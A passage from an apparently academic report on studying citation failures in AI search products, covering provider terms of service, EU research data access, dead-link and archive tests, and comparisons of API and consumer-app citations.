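Researchers who can collect the data may still not have permission to use it. Under Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026), effective 23 March 2026, developers may show a search-based answer only to the person who asked the question, in an application that they own and operate. They may not "cache, frame, syndicate, resell, analyze, train on, or otherwise learn from" these answers.

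Read literally, the ban on analysis covers comparing a claim with the page it cites, which is the basic step in any citation study. The terms also prohibit collecting links by automated means. Developers may store the text of answers for up to two years, but only to evaluate and improve how their application displays those answers. Other exceptions cover users' chat histories, follow-up requests to Google, and legal obligations, but none covers research. The terms don't mention benchmarking, but a benchmark that stores Gemini's answers, scores their links and publishes the results would be hard to reconcile with them.

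An archived 2024 version of Google Cloud's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* already contained a similar ban on storing and analysing search-based answers. On 22 April 2026, Google Cloud expanded the rights to copy and store such answers, but only for people who use one business product through its own user interface.

Seo and colleagues nonetheless collected Gemini's citations in the weeks after the March terms took effect, and they released the dataset. They may have had permission or used a service with different terms. Still, a cautious university might refuse to approve such a study. A researcher who publishes the full answers so that others can check the scores also takes a greater risk than one who publishes only averages.

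The rules can also differ between a provider's API and its app. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* cover its API, while separate consumer terms cover Claude.ai. A study that compares the API with the app has to comply with both sets of terms.

Researchers have also found it harder to obtain the independent search results they need to replace the built-in search. Microsoft used to sell Bing results through an API, but it retired the service in August 2025 and directed developers to a tool that passes Bing results to a language model. The old service was already poorly suited to fixed-retrieval experiments, because Microsoft told developers in its *Bing Search API Legal Information* that they "must not cache or copy results".

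Researchers can buy Google's results from companies that scrape them, loading the result pages automatically and selling the contents, but the legal position of these companies is uncertain. In October 2025, Reddit sued three of them (SerpApi, Oxylabs and AWMProxy) together with Perplexity. Reddit's *Complaint* (2025) alleges that the three disguised their scrapers as ordinary users to get past Google's controls, and that they loaded almost three billion result pages containing Reddit material in two weeks of July 2025. A researcher who buys results from such a company could lose the supply if a court stops the scraping, and may have to explain to an ethics board where the data came from.

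### Why providers keep the text private

Providers' documentation gives few reasons for withholding the retrieved text. xAI mentions only the text's size, which justifies leaving it out by default but not refusing it to someone who asks. Google's terms suggest that competition is a concern, since their examples of misuse include building an index from the links and using the links to find pages to scrape.

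A rival could train its own ranking on a large supply of search results, or resell them. That is a good reason to limit bulk access, but a weaker reason to prevent a study of a few thousand questions, which would reveal very little of an index of billions of pages. Perplexity evidently thinks it can sell ranked excerpts without ruining its business, although a smaller company trying to attract developers may have less to lose than Google.

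Licensing may be a stronger reason. Google and OpenAI both license Reddit's content, and Amani and colleagues found that Reddit was one of the main sources in the results ChatGPT receives. A licence to show a post to a language model does not necessarily allow the provider to give every developer a copy. Reddit's lawsuit also suggests that website owners will go to court over unauthorised copies. However, licensing does not prevent a provider from letting researchers reuse text that they cannot read, as Anthropic does with its encrypted results.

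Providers could also reasonably worry that more disclosure would help publishers manipulate citations. Publishers who know exactly which passages reach the generator can rewrite their pages until the system picks them, and an industry already exists to get pages cited in AI answers. But publishers can already ask the same question repeatedly and see which links appear, and OpenAI and xAI disclose which pages the model consulted without citing. The exact text would add useful detail about how the system cuts pages. To limit this risk, a provider could give the text only to approved researchers or release it after a few months.

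Privacy matters most when researchers want records of other people's searches, which can reveal illnesses or debts. Google included privacy among its objections in September 2025, when a US judge ordered it to share some of its search data with competitors after finding it had an illegal monopoly. The privacy argument hardly applies to the experiments described here, because an experimenter who sends test questions from a new account does not need anyone else's records.

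### Access under the EU's Digital Services Act

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, a 2022 EU law on online services, gives approved researchers a right to data, but only from online platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as very large. Designation requires an average of at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A national regulator reviews each application and sends the request to the company. The detailed rules for this procedure took effect on 29 October 2025.

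Google Search has had this status since 2023. Researchers have their best case with AI Overviews, because they appear within Google Search. In March 2024, the Commission asked Google and Microsoft how their search engines limited the risks of generative AI, including false answers, so it evidently considers such features covered by the law. X is also a designated platform, so the law may cover Grok where it is part of X. But these designations do not cover the separate Gemini, Claude and Perplexity apps.

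OpenAI has reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search function for the six months to September 2025, well above the threshold. But researchers gain a right to data only if the Commission designates the service, and the obligations begin four months after it notifies the company.

The research must also concern systemic risks in the EU, such as risks to public health. This probably excludes a study of museum opening hours, though a study of unsupported medical advice could qualify. The company can ask the regulator to change the request if disclosure would expose trade secrets or create a security problem, and it could well argue this about the text its search engine selects.

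A successful request would give researchers records but no control over the system. Suppose Google handed over the text behind the AI Overview that told the parent to keep the child awake. Researchers could see whether any retrieved page contained that advice, and they could give the same text to other generators. But they could not run Google's generator on better documents, because Article 40 grants access to data and does not require a company to run experiments. Article 40 also covers publicly accessible data, which would mostly help researchers collect finished answers and their links.

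### The least a provider would have to disclose

Most of these obstacles do not require a provider to open its index or publish its ranking rules.

| Obstacle | Smallest change that would remove it |
|---|---|
| Outsiders can't tell whether two models received the same text | A fingerprint of each retrieved document |
| Outsiders can't read the retrieved text or see where the system cut it | A log of the exact text, for the researcher's own questions |
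| The documents change between runs | A replay mode, which gives a saved retrieved set to the generator again |
| Outsiders can't repair one document and leave the rest | A replay mode that lets the researcher add, remove or edit a document |
| The index, ranking or model changes without notice | A version number for each in every response; dated versions for repeating old tests |
| The terms prohibit storage and analysis | A written exception for research, including publication of the answers |

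A fingerprint is a short code computed from a text, and in practice it changes whenever the text does. It doesn't reveal the text, so it avoids most of the licensing problem. If OpenAI had supplied fingerprints, Seo and colleagues could have checked whether GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini received the same documents, and compared the two models on the questions where they did. A changed date at the top of a page produces a new fingerprint even if the rest is identical, but computing one for each passage would reduce this problem.

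Keeping a log should be feasible for providers. Under its terms, Google already stores prompts and outputs from search-based answers for 30 days and can use them for debugging and testing. The terms do not specify whether this includes the retrieved text. If so, Google could show developers the text retrieved for their own prompts without collecting anything new.

Index version numbers are cheaper to provide than dated versions of the index, because the provider does not have to keep old indexes running. Researchers could not repeat an old experiment with only a version number, but if the number changed during a study, they could separate the answers collected before and after the change. At present, they could mistake such a change for a difference between two models tested a week apart.

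An editable replay mode would help the most. For the museum question, the researcher could save the home page and travel blog that the system retrieved, make a second set that adds the page of opening hours, and run both sets several times with the original model and a better one from the same provider. This would fill all four cells of the table for a commercial product without requiring the provider to explain how its search chose the blog.

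## What web addresses, search records and stand-in systems can show

Until providers offer a replay mode, researchers have to rely on indirect evidence. They can test whether cited web addresses exist, compare citations with records of what the search returned, or study a more open system in place of the product. With each approach, they can attribute some failures to retrieval or generation, but only by making an assumption that may be false.

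### Dead links and the archive test

Rao and colleagues tested the web addresses that ten Google, OpenAI and Anthropic models, mostly from 2025, cited in answers collected by another team. All ten models could search the web. Depending on the model, 5–18% of the addresses did not resolve, meaning that a request for the page returned an error or no response. The researchers classed 3–13% of all addresses as fabricated.

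As before, a dead address counts as expired if the Wayback Machine has a copy from any date, and as fabricated if it has none.

| Model | Addresses | Did not resolve | Fabricated | Expired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% | 5.2% |
| OpenAI deep research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1,735 | 8.5% | 3.2% | 5.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2,433 | 5.4% | 4.6% | 0.8% |
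| GPT-4o search preview | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini search preview | 402 | 8.7% | 8.7% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 296 | 7.4% | 7.4% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 336 | 5.4% | 5.4% | 0% |

Knowing whether a dead link ever worked could help to identify whether the search or the generator caused the failure. A search index may still list a page that has since disappeared, so an expired link may come from the search. An address that never existed is unlikely to be in an index, so the generator probably produced it. This reasoning assumes that a page missing from the web archive never existed.

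Rao and colleagues call their fabrication rates lower bounds, partly because they did not count pages that blocked automated visitors. But other errors push the rates up. The archive never copied some real pages, and some addresses that failed the automated check still work. The researchers used a real browser to open a sample of 65 addresses that had given connection errors, and about half led to a working page or a site that was clearly still running.

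Amani and colleagues applied a test similar to the archive test to ChatGPT citations in donated conversations. Because their records also include the addresses the search returned, they show how often the archive test raises a false alarm.

| ChatGPT citations | Total | Dead, no archived copy | Dead, archived copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returned by the search | 159,580 | 3,190 (2.0%) | 2,566 (1.6%) |
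| Not returned by the search | 8,930 | 87 (1.0%) | 68 (0.8%) |

Of the 3,277 addresses that the test would classify as fabricated, 97% had come from the search, so the generator did not invent them. Most were probably real pages that disappeared before the archive could copy them. Some of the conversations were years old, which gave pages more time to disappear, but age does not explain every case. The test also flagged 1.8% of the addresses cited in the researchers' own 2026 runs of Claude Sonnet 4.6, even though the search had returned every cited address.

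If the test wrongly flags about 2% of addresses, false alarms could account for much of the 3.2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They are less likely to explain the 13.3% for Google's deep research agent, although an expired Gemini redirect would also look fabricated.

### Four models with no expired links

None of the dead links cited by four OpenAI models had an archived copy. Rao and colleagues conclude that whenever these models cite a dead link, they have fabricated it. The researchers say the pattern is consistent with links that do not come from retrieval, but they cannot confirm this without access to the retrieval system.

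The published percentages imply that the pattern rests on only 109 dead links, between 18 and 35 per model. If 15% of a model's dead links were expired pages, as they were for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a sample of 18 would contain no expired pages about one time in twenty. All four models having none would be much less likely, so the pattern is probably not due to chance.

But that cause need not be a lack of retrieval. A model that writes addresses from memory can also reproduce those of real pages that have since expired. In the ChatGPT records, expired pages made up 45% of dead links among addresses that the search had returned and 44% among those it had not. The share of expired pages is therefore almost no help in telling whether an address came from the search. A complete absence of expired pages would be surprising whether or not the addresses came from the search.

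It could instead come from how the researchers extracted or looked up the addresses. For example, if an address ended in a tracking tag and the archive had stored the page without it, the lookup could miss the copy.

The donated records also make it unlikely that such models generally cite without retrieval. In ChatGPT, 93.8% of GPT-4.1's citations and 90.3% of GPT-4.1 mini's came from search results. However, ChatGPT is a consumer product and may have handled citations differently from the versions that Rao and colleagues tested.

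### Dead links that the search supplied

In a second test, Rao and colleagues put questions from 32 academic and professional fields to GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to their appendix, they took the GPT-5.1 and Claude addresses from each response's list of search results, which may include pages the answer does not cite. About 8.5% of the GPT-5.1 addresses and 9.4% of the Claude addresses did not resolve. For Claude, the figure reached 17.4% in healthcare and medicine.

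These dead links came from the search tool. They count as citation failures only if the generator cites them, but they show that a search tool can give a generator many dead links.

The researchers then gave the three models a tool that checks whether an address works, and asked them to correct their citations. On 435 questions, the share of broken links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude. GPT-5.1 and Claude could search again while correcting, so they may have found new pages. Gemini had to check its links in a separate step without web search, because Google's interface did not then allow both tools at once.

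The Gemini result therefore shows that most dead links can be fixed after the search has finished, even if the search supplied them. Hardly any of these links needed better retrieval. But the tool checks only whether a page exists, so a model could replace a dead link with a working page that does not support the sentence.

### Comparing returned and cited pages

A search record is more direct evidence of where an address came from. The generator did not invent an address that the search returned, and if the record is complete, the generator must have got any other address elsewhere.

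Amani and colleagues took search records from the donated chat logs, where the provider's data export included them, and from their own runs of 1,000 prompts through the providers' APIs.

| System | Addresses returned | Addresses cited | Share of cited addresses that the search had returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, donated records | 1,196,238 | 168,510 | 94.7% |
| Claude, donated records | 27,162 | 5,668 | 95.4% |
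| Grok, donated records | 110,684 | 1,950 | 99.6% |
| GPT-5.3-chat, API | 4,940 | 534 | 98.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, API | 17,086 | 6,790 | 100% |
| Grok-4.3, API | 17,090 | 4,406 | 99.0% |

DeepSeek's records also show 100%, but their format attaches citations only to search results, so they could not have shown any page the model had cited from memory.

Of the 8,930 addresses missing from ChatGPT's search results, 89% worked, and many led to Wikipedia. Amani and colleagues attribute these addresses to parametric memory, but a user may have pasted an address into the conversation, or the model may have followed a link on a page it had opened. An address's absence from the search results is therefore evidence about where it came from, but someone still has to check whether the page supports the sentence that cites it.

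Between June and September 2026, Chen and Koudas collected daily answers to 651 questions about home internet services in the United States. These answers included links but no search records, so the researchers sent the questions to OpenAI's API again, 13 times on 11 days up to 7 October, and saved the queries and ranked lists of pages. All 22,315 addresses cited in these replays were among the pages the search had returned. The same was true of 2,107 citations in a second market, business software.

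In the paper, "ChatGPT" refers to GPT-5.4 nano, a small model used through the API. The results are consistent with a system that lets the model link only to pages its search returned, but they do not show that the consumer product always works that way.

These records also make it possible to separate two steps that finished answers combine. Tannenbaum (2026), in *Scoring With the Engine*, writes the chance of a citation as

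$$P(C)=P(E)\,P(C\mid E),$$

where $E$ means that the page was available to be cited and $C$ means that the system cited it. As with the success rate $s=p\,u$ of a finished system, the product alone does not determine its two factors, but a search record shows both steps. In the replays by Chen and Koudas, the search returned 26 pages per question on average and the model cited 3. It cited 43.8% of the pages ranked first and 3.5% of those ranked 11th to 20th.

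But a record of addresses shows only where the links came from. The model can take an address from the search and write the sentence from memory. Chen and Koudas found that in 46% of cases where ChatGPT named a brand the question had not mentioned, none of the cited pages named that brand. The finding that every cited page had been retrieved therefore doesn't show how many citations support their sentences.

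### What it means to explain 32% of the variation

Chen and Koudas also report that retrieval explains 32% of the variation in citations between pages of the same website (95% interval 24% to 42%), compared with 2.8% for page properties. They compared pages within a website because popular sites receive more citations for many reasons unrelated to any one page. For each page, they measured how often the replayed searches returned it and how often it ranked in the top five, then tested how well these two measures predicted its citations during the earlier 90 days.

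Let $y$ be a page's citation count on a logarithmic scale, $\bar y_w$ the average for its website, and $\hat y$ the predicted value. The share explained is

$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum(y-\hat y)^2}{\sum(y-\bar y_w)^2}.$$

Suppose two pages of one website received 31 and 7 citations. The researchers add one to each count and take the base-2 logarithm, which gives 5 and 3. Both values are 1 away from the average of 4, so the squared distances add up to 2. If the retrieval data predict 4.5 and 3.5, the squared errors add up to 0.5, so retrieval explains 75% of the variation.

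This measures prediction, so it does not mean that retrieval causes 32% of citations or that generation accounts for the other 68%. Part of the remainder is chance, and part comes from changes over time. The replays took place after the collection and explained 14% of the variation in the first two weeks but 42% in the last days.

The 2.8% doesn't measure the generator's influence either. The comparison shows that knowing which pages the search returned predicts citations better than knowing page properties such as length, headings, age and how well the text matches the questions. In the business software market, the figures were 30% and 10.0%, and the difference could be due to chance.

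The generator also influences what the researchers call retrieval, because it writes the search queries. When ChatGPT's model had recommended a brand for a question without searching, it included that brand in its queries 67% of the time, compared with 11% otherwise. Some of the 32% may therefore reflect the model's own knowledge.

The order of the results matters for a similar reason. In an experiment, Chen and Koudas gave each model eight stored sources for each of 100 questions and rotated their order. With the text unchanged, the model behind ChatGPT cited a source in 60% of answers when it came first and 43% when it came last. Gemini's model showed no such preference. A high rank can therefore lead to more citations partly because of how a particular generator processes its input.

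None of these figures measures citation failures. A page can receive hundreds of citations because the search often returns it, even if it doesn't support the sentences that cite it.

### The developer interface as a stand-in for ChatGPT

Many studies use a provider's API because it is easier to automate and reveals more than the consumer app. Their results apply to the app only if the two retrieve and cite in similar ways. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether this is true of ChatGPT in *Understanding ChatGPT Citations*.

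They chose 80 real user questions in English and Chinese and ran each one 20 times on ChatGPT's website with GPT-5.3 Instant and 20 times with GPT-5.5 Instant. During each run, they recorded the data the website sent to their browser, including the pages found and the references selected. They also ran each question 20 times through OpenAI's API with the corresponding model, and collected up to five pages of Google results. They collected all the data for each question within three days.

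The table shows how many of the sources cited by ChatGPT's website also appeared in each stand-in.

| Stand-in | Exact pages: GPT-5.3 / GPT-5.5 | Websites: GPT-5.3 / GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Google results | 9.4% / 6.4% | 26.1% / 22.8% |
| Pages cited through the API | 12.3% / 13.0% | 23.3% / 23.9% |
| All pages listed by the API | 22.9% / 22.5% | 38.3% / 38.1% |
| All pages listed by the API, plus Google results | 28.3% / 26.2% | 50.3% / 48.7% |

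Even with 20 runs per question, the API's lists contained fewer than a quarter of the pages that the website cited.

Part of the gap is due to chance, because ChatGPT's searches vary from run to run. Over 20 runs on the website, 41% of the pages found with GPT-5.3 and 45% of those found with GPT-5.5 appeared only once. A second set of 20 website runs would therefore miss many pages from the first, but Jiang and colleagues do not report how many. Their measure weights a page cited in one run the same as a page cited in all 20, and it counts some supporting pages that ChatGPT attaches to a reference but may not display separately.

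A paired comparison suggests that chance does not fully explain the differences between website and API answers. In *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026) put 117 product questions to ChatGPT's website three times each, and sent the same question to the API a fraction of a second after capturing each answer. On average, the two answers shared 12.0% of their combined websites, compared with 14.8% for Gemini. Using the same measure, Sielinski found a typical overlap of 33–40% between ChatGPT's search answers on different days. The two studies used different questions, so the comparison is rough, but ChatGPT's website and API appear to differ from each other more than repeated runs through the same one do.

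Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues could not be sure that the website and the API used the same model, because the website did not display a model name and they had to rely on what the chatbot said when asked. Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026), in *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, had better information, since GPT-5.3 Instant was the website's default model when they compared it with the API version. On 401 questions from two tests of bias and safety, the website and the API often cited different sources even when they gave the same answer.

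With search switched off, the website was still less accurate than the API on both tests, by about two or three percentage points, so search cannot explain that difference. Hidden instructions or other processing around the model may have contributed. A researcher who moves from the website to the API may therefore change both retrieval and generation, even if the model's name stays the same.

Google's results are an even weaker stand-in. Chen and Koudas searched Google with the queries the models had written, and found that 97% of the pages ChatGPT had retrieved were missing from Google's top 50. The same was true of 93% of the pages Gemini cited, although Gemini uses Google Search. Another company's AI product is no better as a stand-in. Tannenbaum, who works for a company that monitors citations, compared four products on 15 commercial questions on the same day. In 85% of the pairwise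 comparisons, the two products cited none of the same pages.

### What this means for API studies

Citation failure rates measured through an API, such as CiteTrace's, apply only to that API. The corresponding consumer app might do better or worse, and the low overlap in sources does not show which.

The API is also a poor way to investigate a single bad answer from ChatGPT's website, because the two may retrieve different pages. Suppose the website cites the museum's home page for a false claim about its Monday hours. A researcher who asks the same question through the API may find the correct hours in the pages it lists, but that does not prove that the website's model had them and failed to use them.

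This problem may affect studies of suitability less than studies of fidelity, because two systems that cite different pages may still cite the same kinds of website. The API's lists contained 38% of the cited websites and about 23% of the exact pages. However, 38% is still low, and two pages on one website can differ in quality.

Experiments through an API can still establish what causes citation failures in the system they test. To check whether a result also holds in the app, researchers could repeat a small sample of questions through both the API and the app and compare the failure rates. They should also check which model answered each time. Jiang and colleagues found that two of their sessions on ChatGPT's website silently switched to a different model after 14 and 16 successful runs.

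### Bounds from partial records

Even partial records can put bounds on how many failures each stage caused. Suppose a tourist office finds 100 failed citations in answers about its museums. It knows which addresses the search returned for each answer, but not what text reached the generator.

As before, the office labels each failure by whether the evidence reached the generator. It counts a link to an address that the search never returned as a generation failure. It then downloads the returned pages and sorts the failures into four groups.

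| What the office finds | Failures | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| The search never returned the cited address | 10 | Generation |
| The cited page lacks the evidence, but another returned page has it | 35 | Probably generation |
| No returned page has the evidence | 40 | Probably retrieval |
| Some returned pages cannot be downloaded, and the rest lack the evidence | 15 | Unknown |

The office can identify the cause of only the first 10 failures from the search record alone. In the other 90, the search returned the cited page but the page does not support the sentence, so either retrieval or generation could be at fault. Generation therefore caused between 10 and 100 of the failures, and retrieval between 0 and 90.

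The downloads narrow these ranges if they match the text that the generator received. Generation then accounts for at least $10+35=45$ failures and at most $45+15=60$, which leaves between 40 and 55 for retrieval. Without that assumption, the wider ranges still apply, because the system may have cut the evidence from some of the 35 pages before the generator read them, and some of the 40 answers may have used older copies that contained the evidence.

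Attributing even the first 10 failures to generation assumes that the search log is complete. If the search returned four of those addresses but the log omitted them, the minimum number of failures attributable to generation falls from 10 to 6.

The ranges also apply only to labels, which do not settle what would have prevented each failure.

If researchers had records of the exact text a system retrieved, they could check it directly instead of relying on the assumption about downloads. European researchers may soon be able to request such records for ChatGPT. According to Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026. The Digital Services Act's data access rules should therefore apply to it from around the end of 2026.
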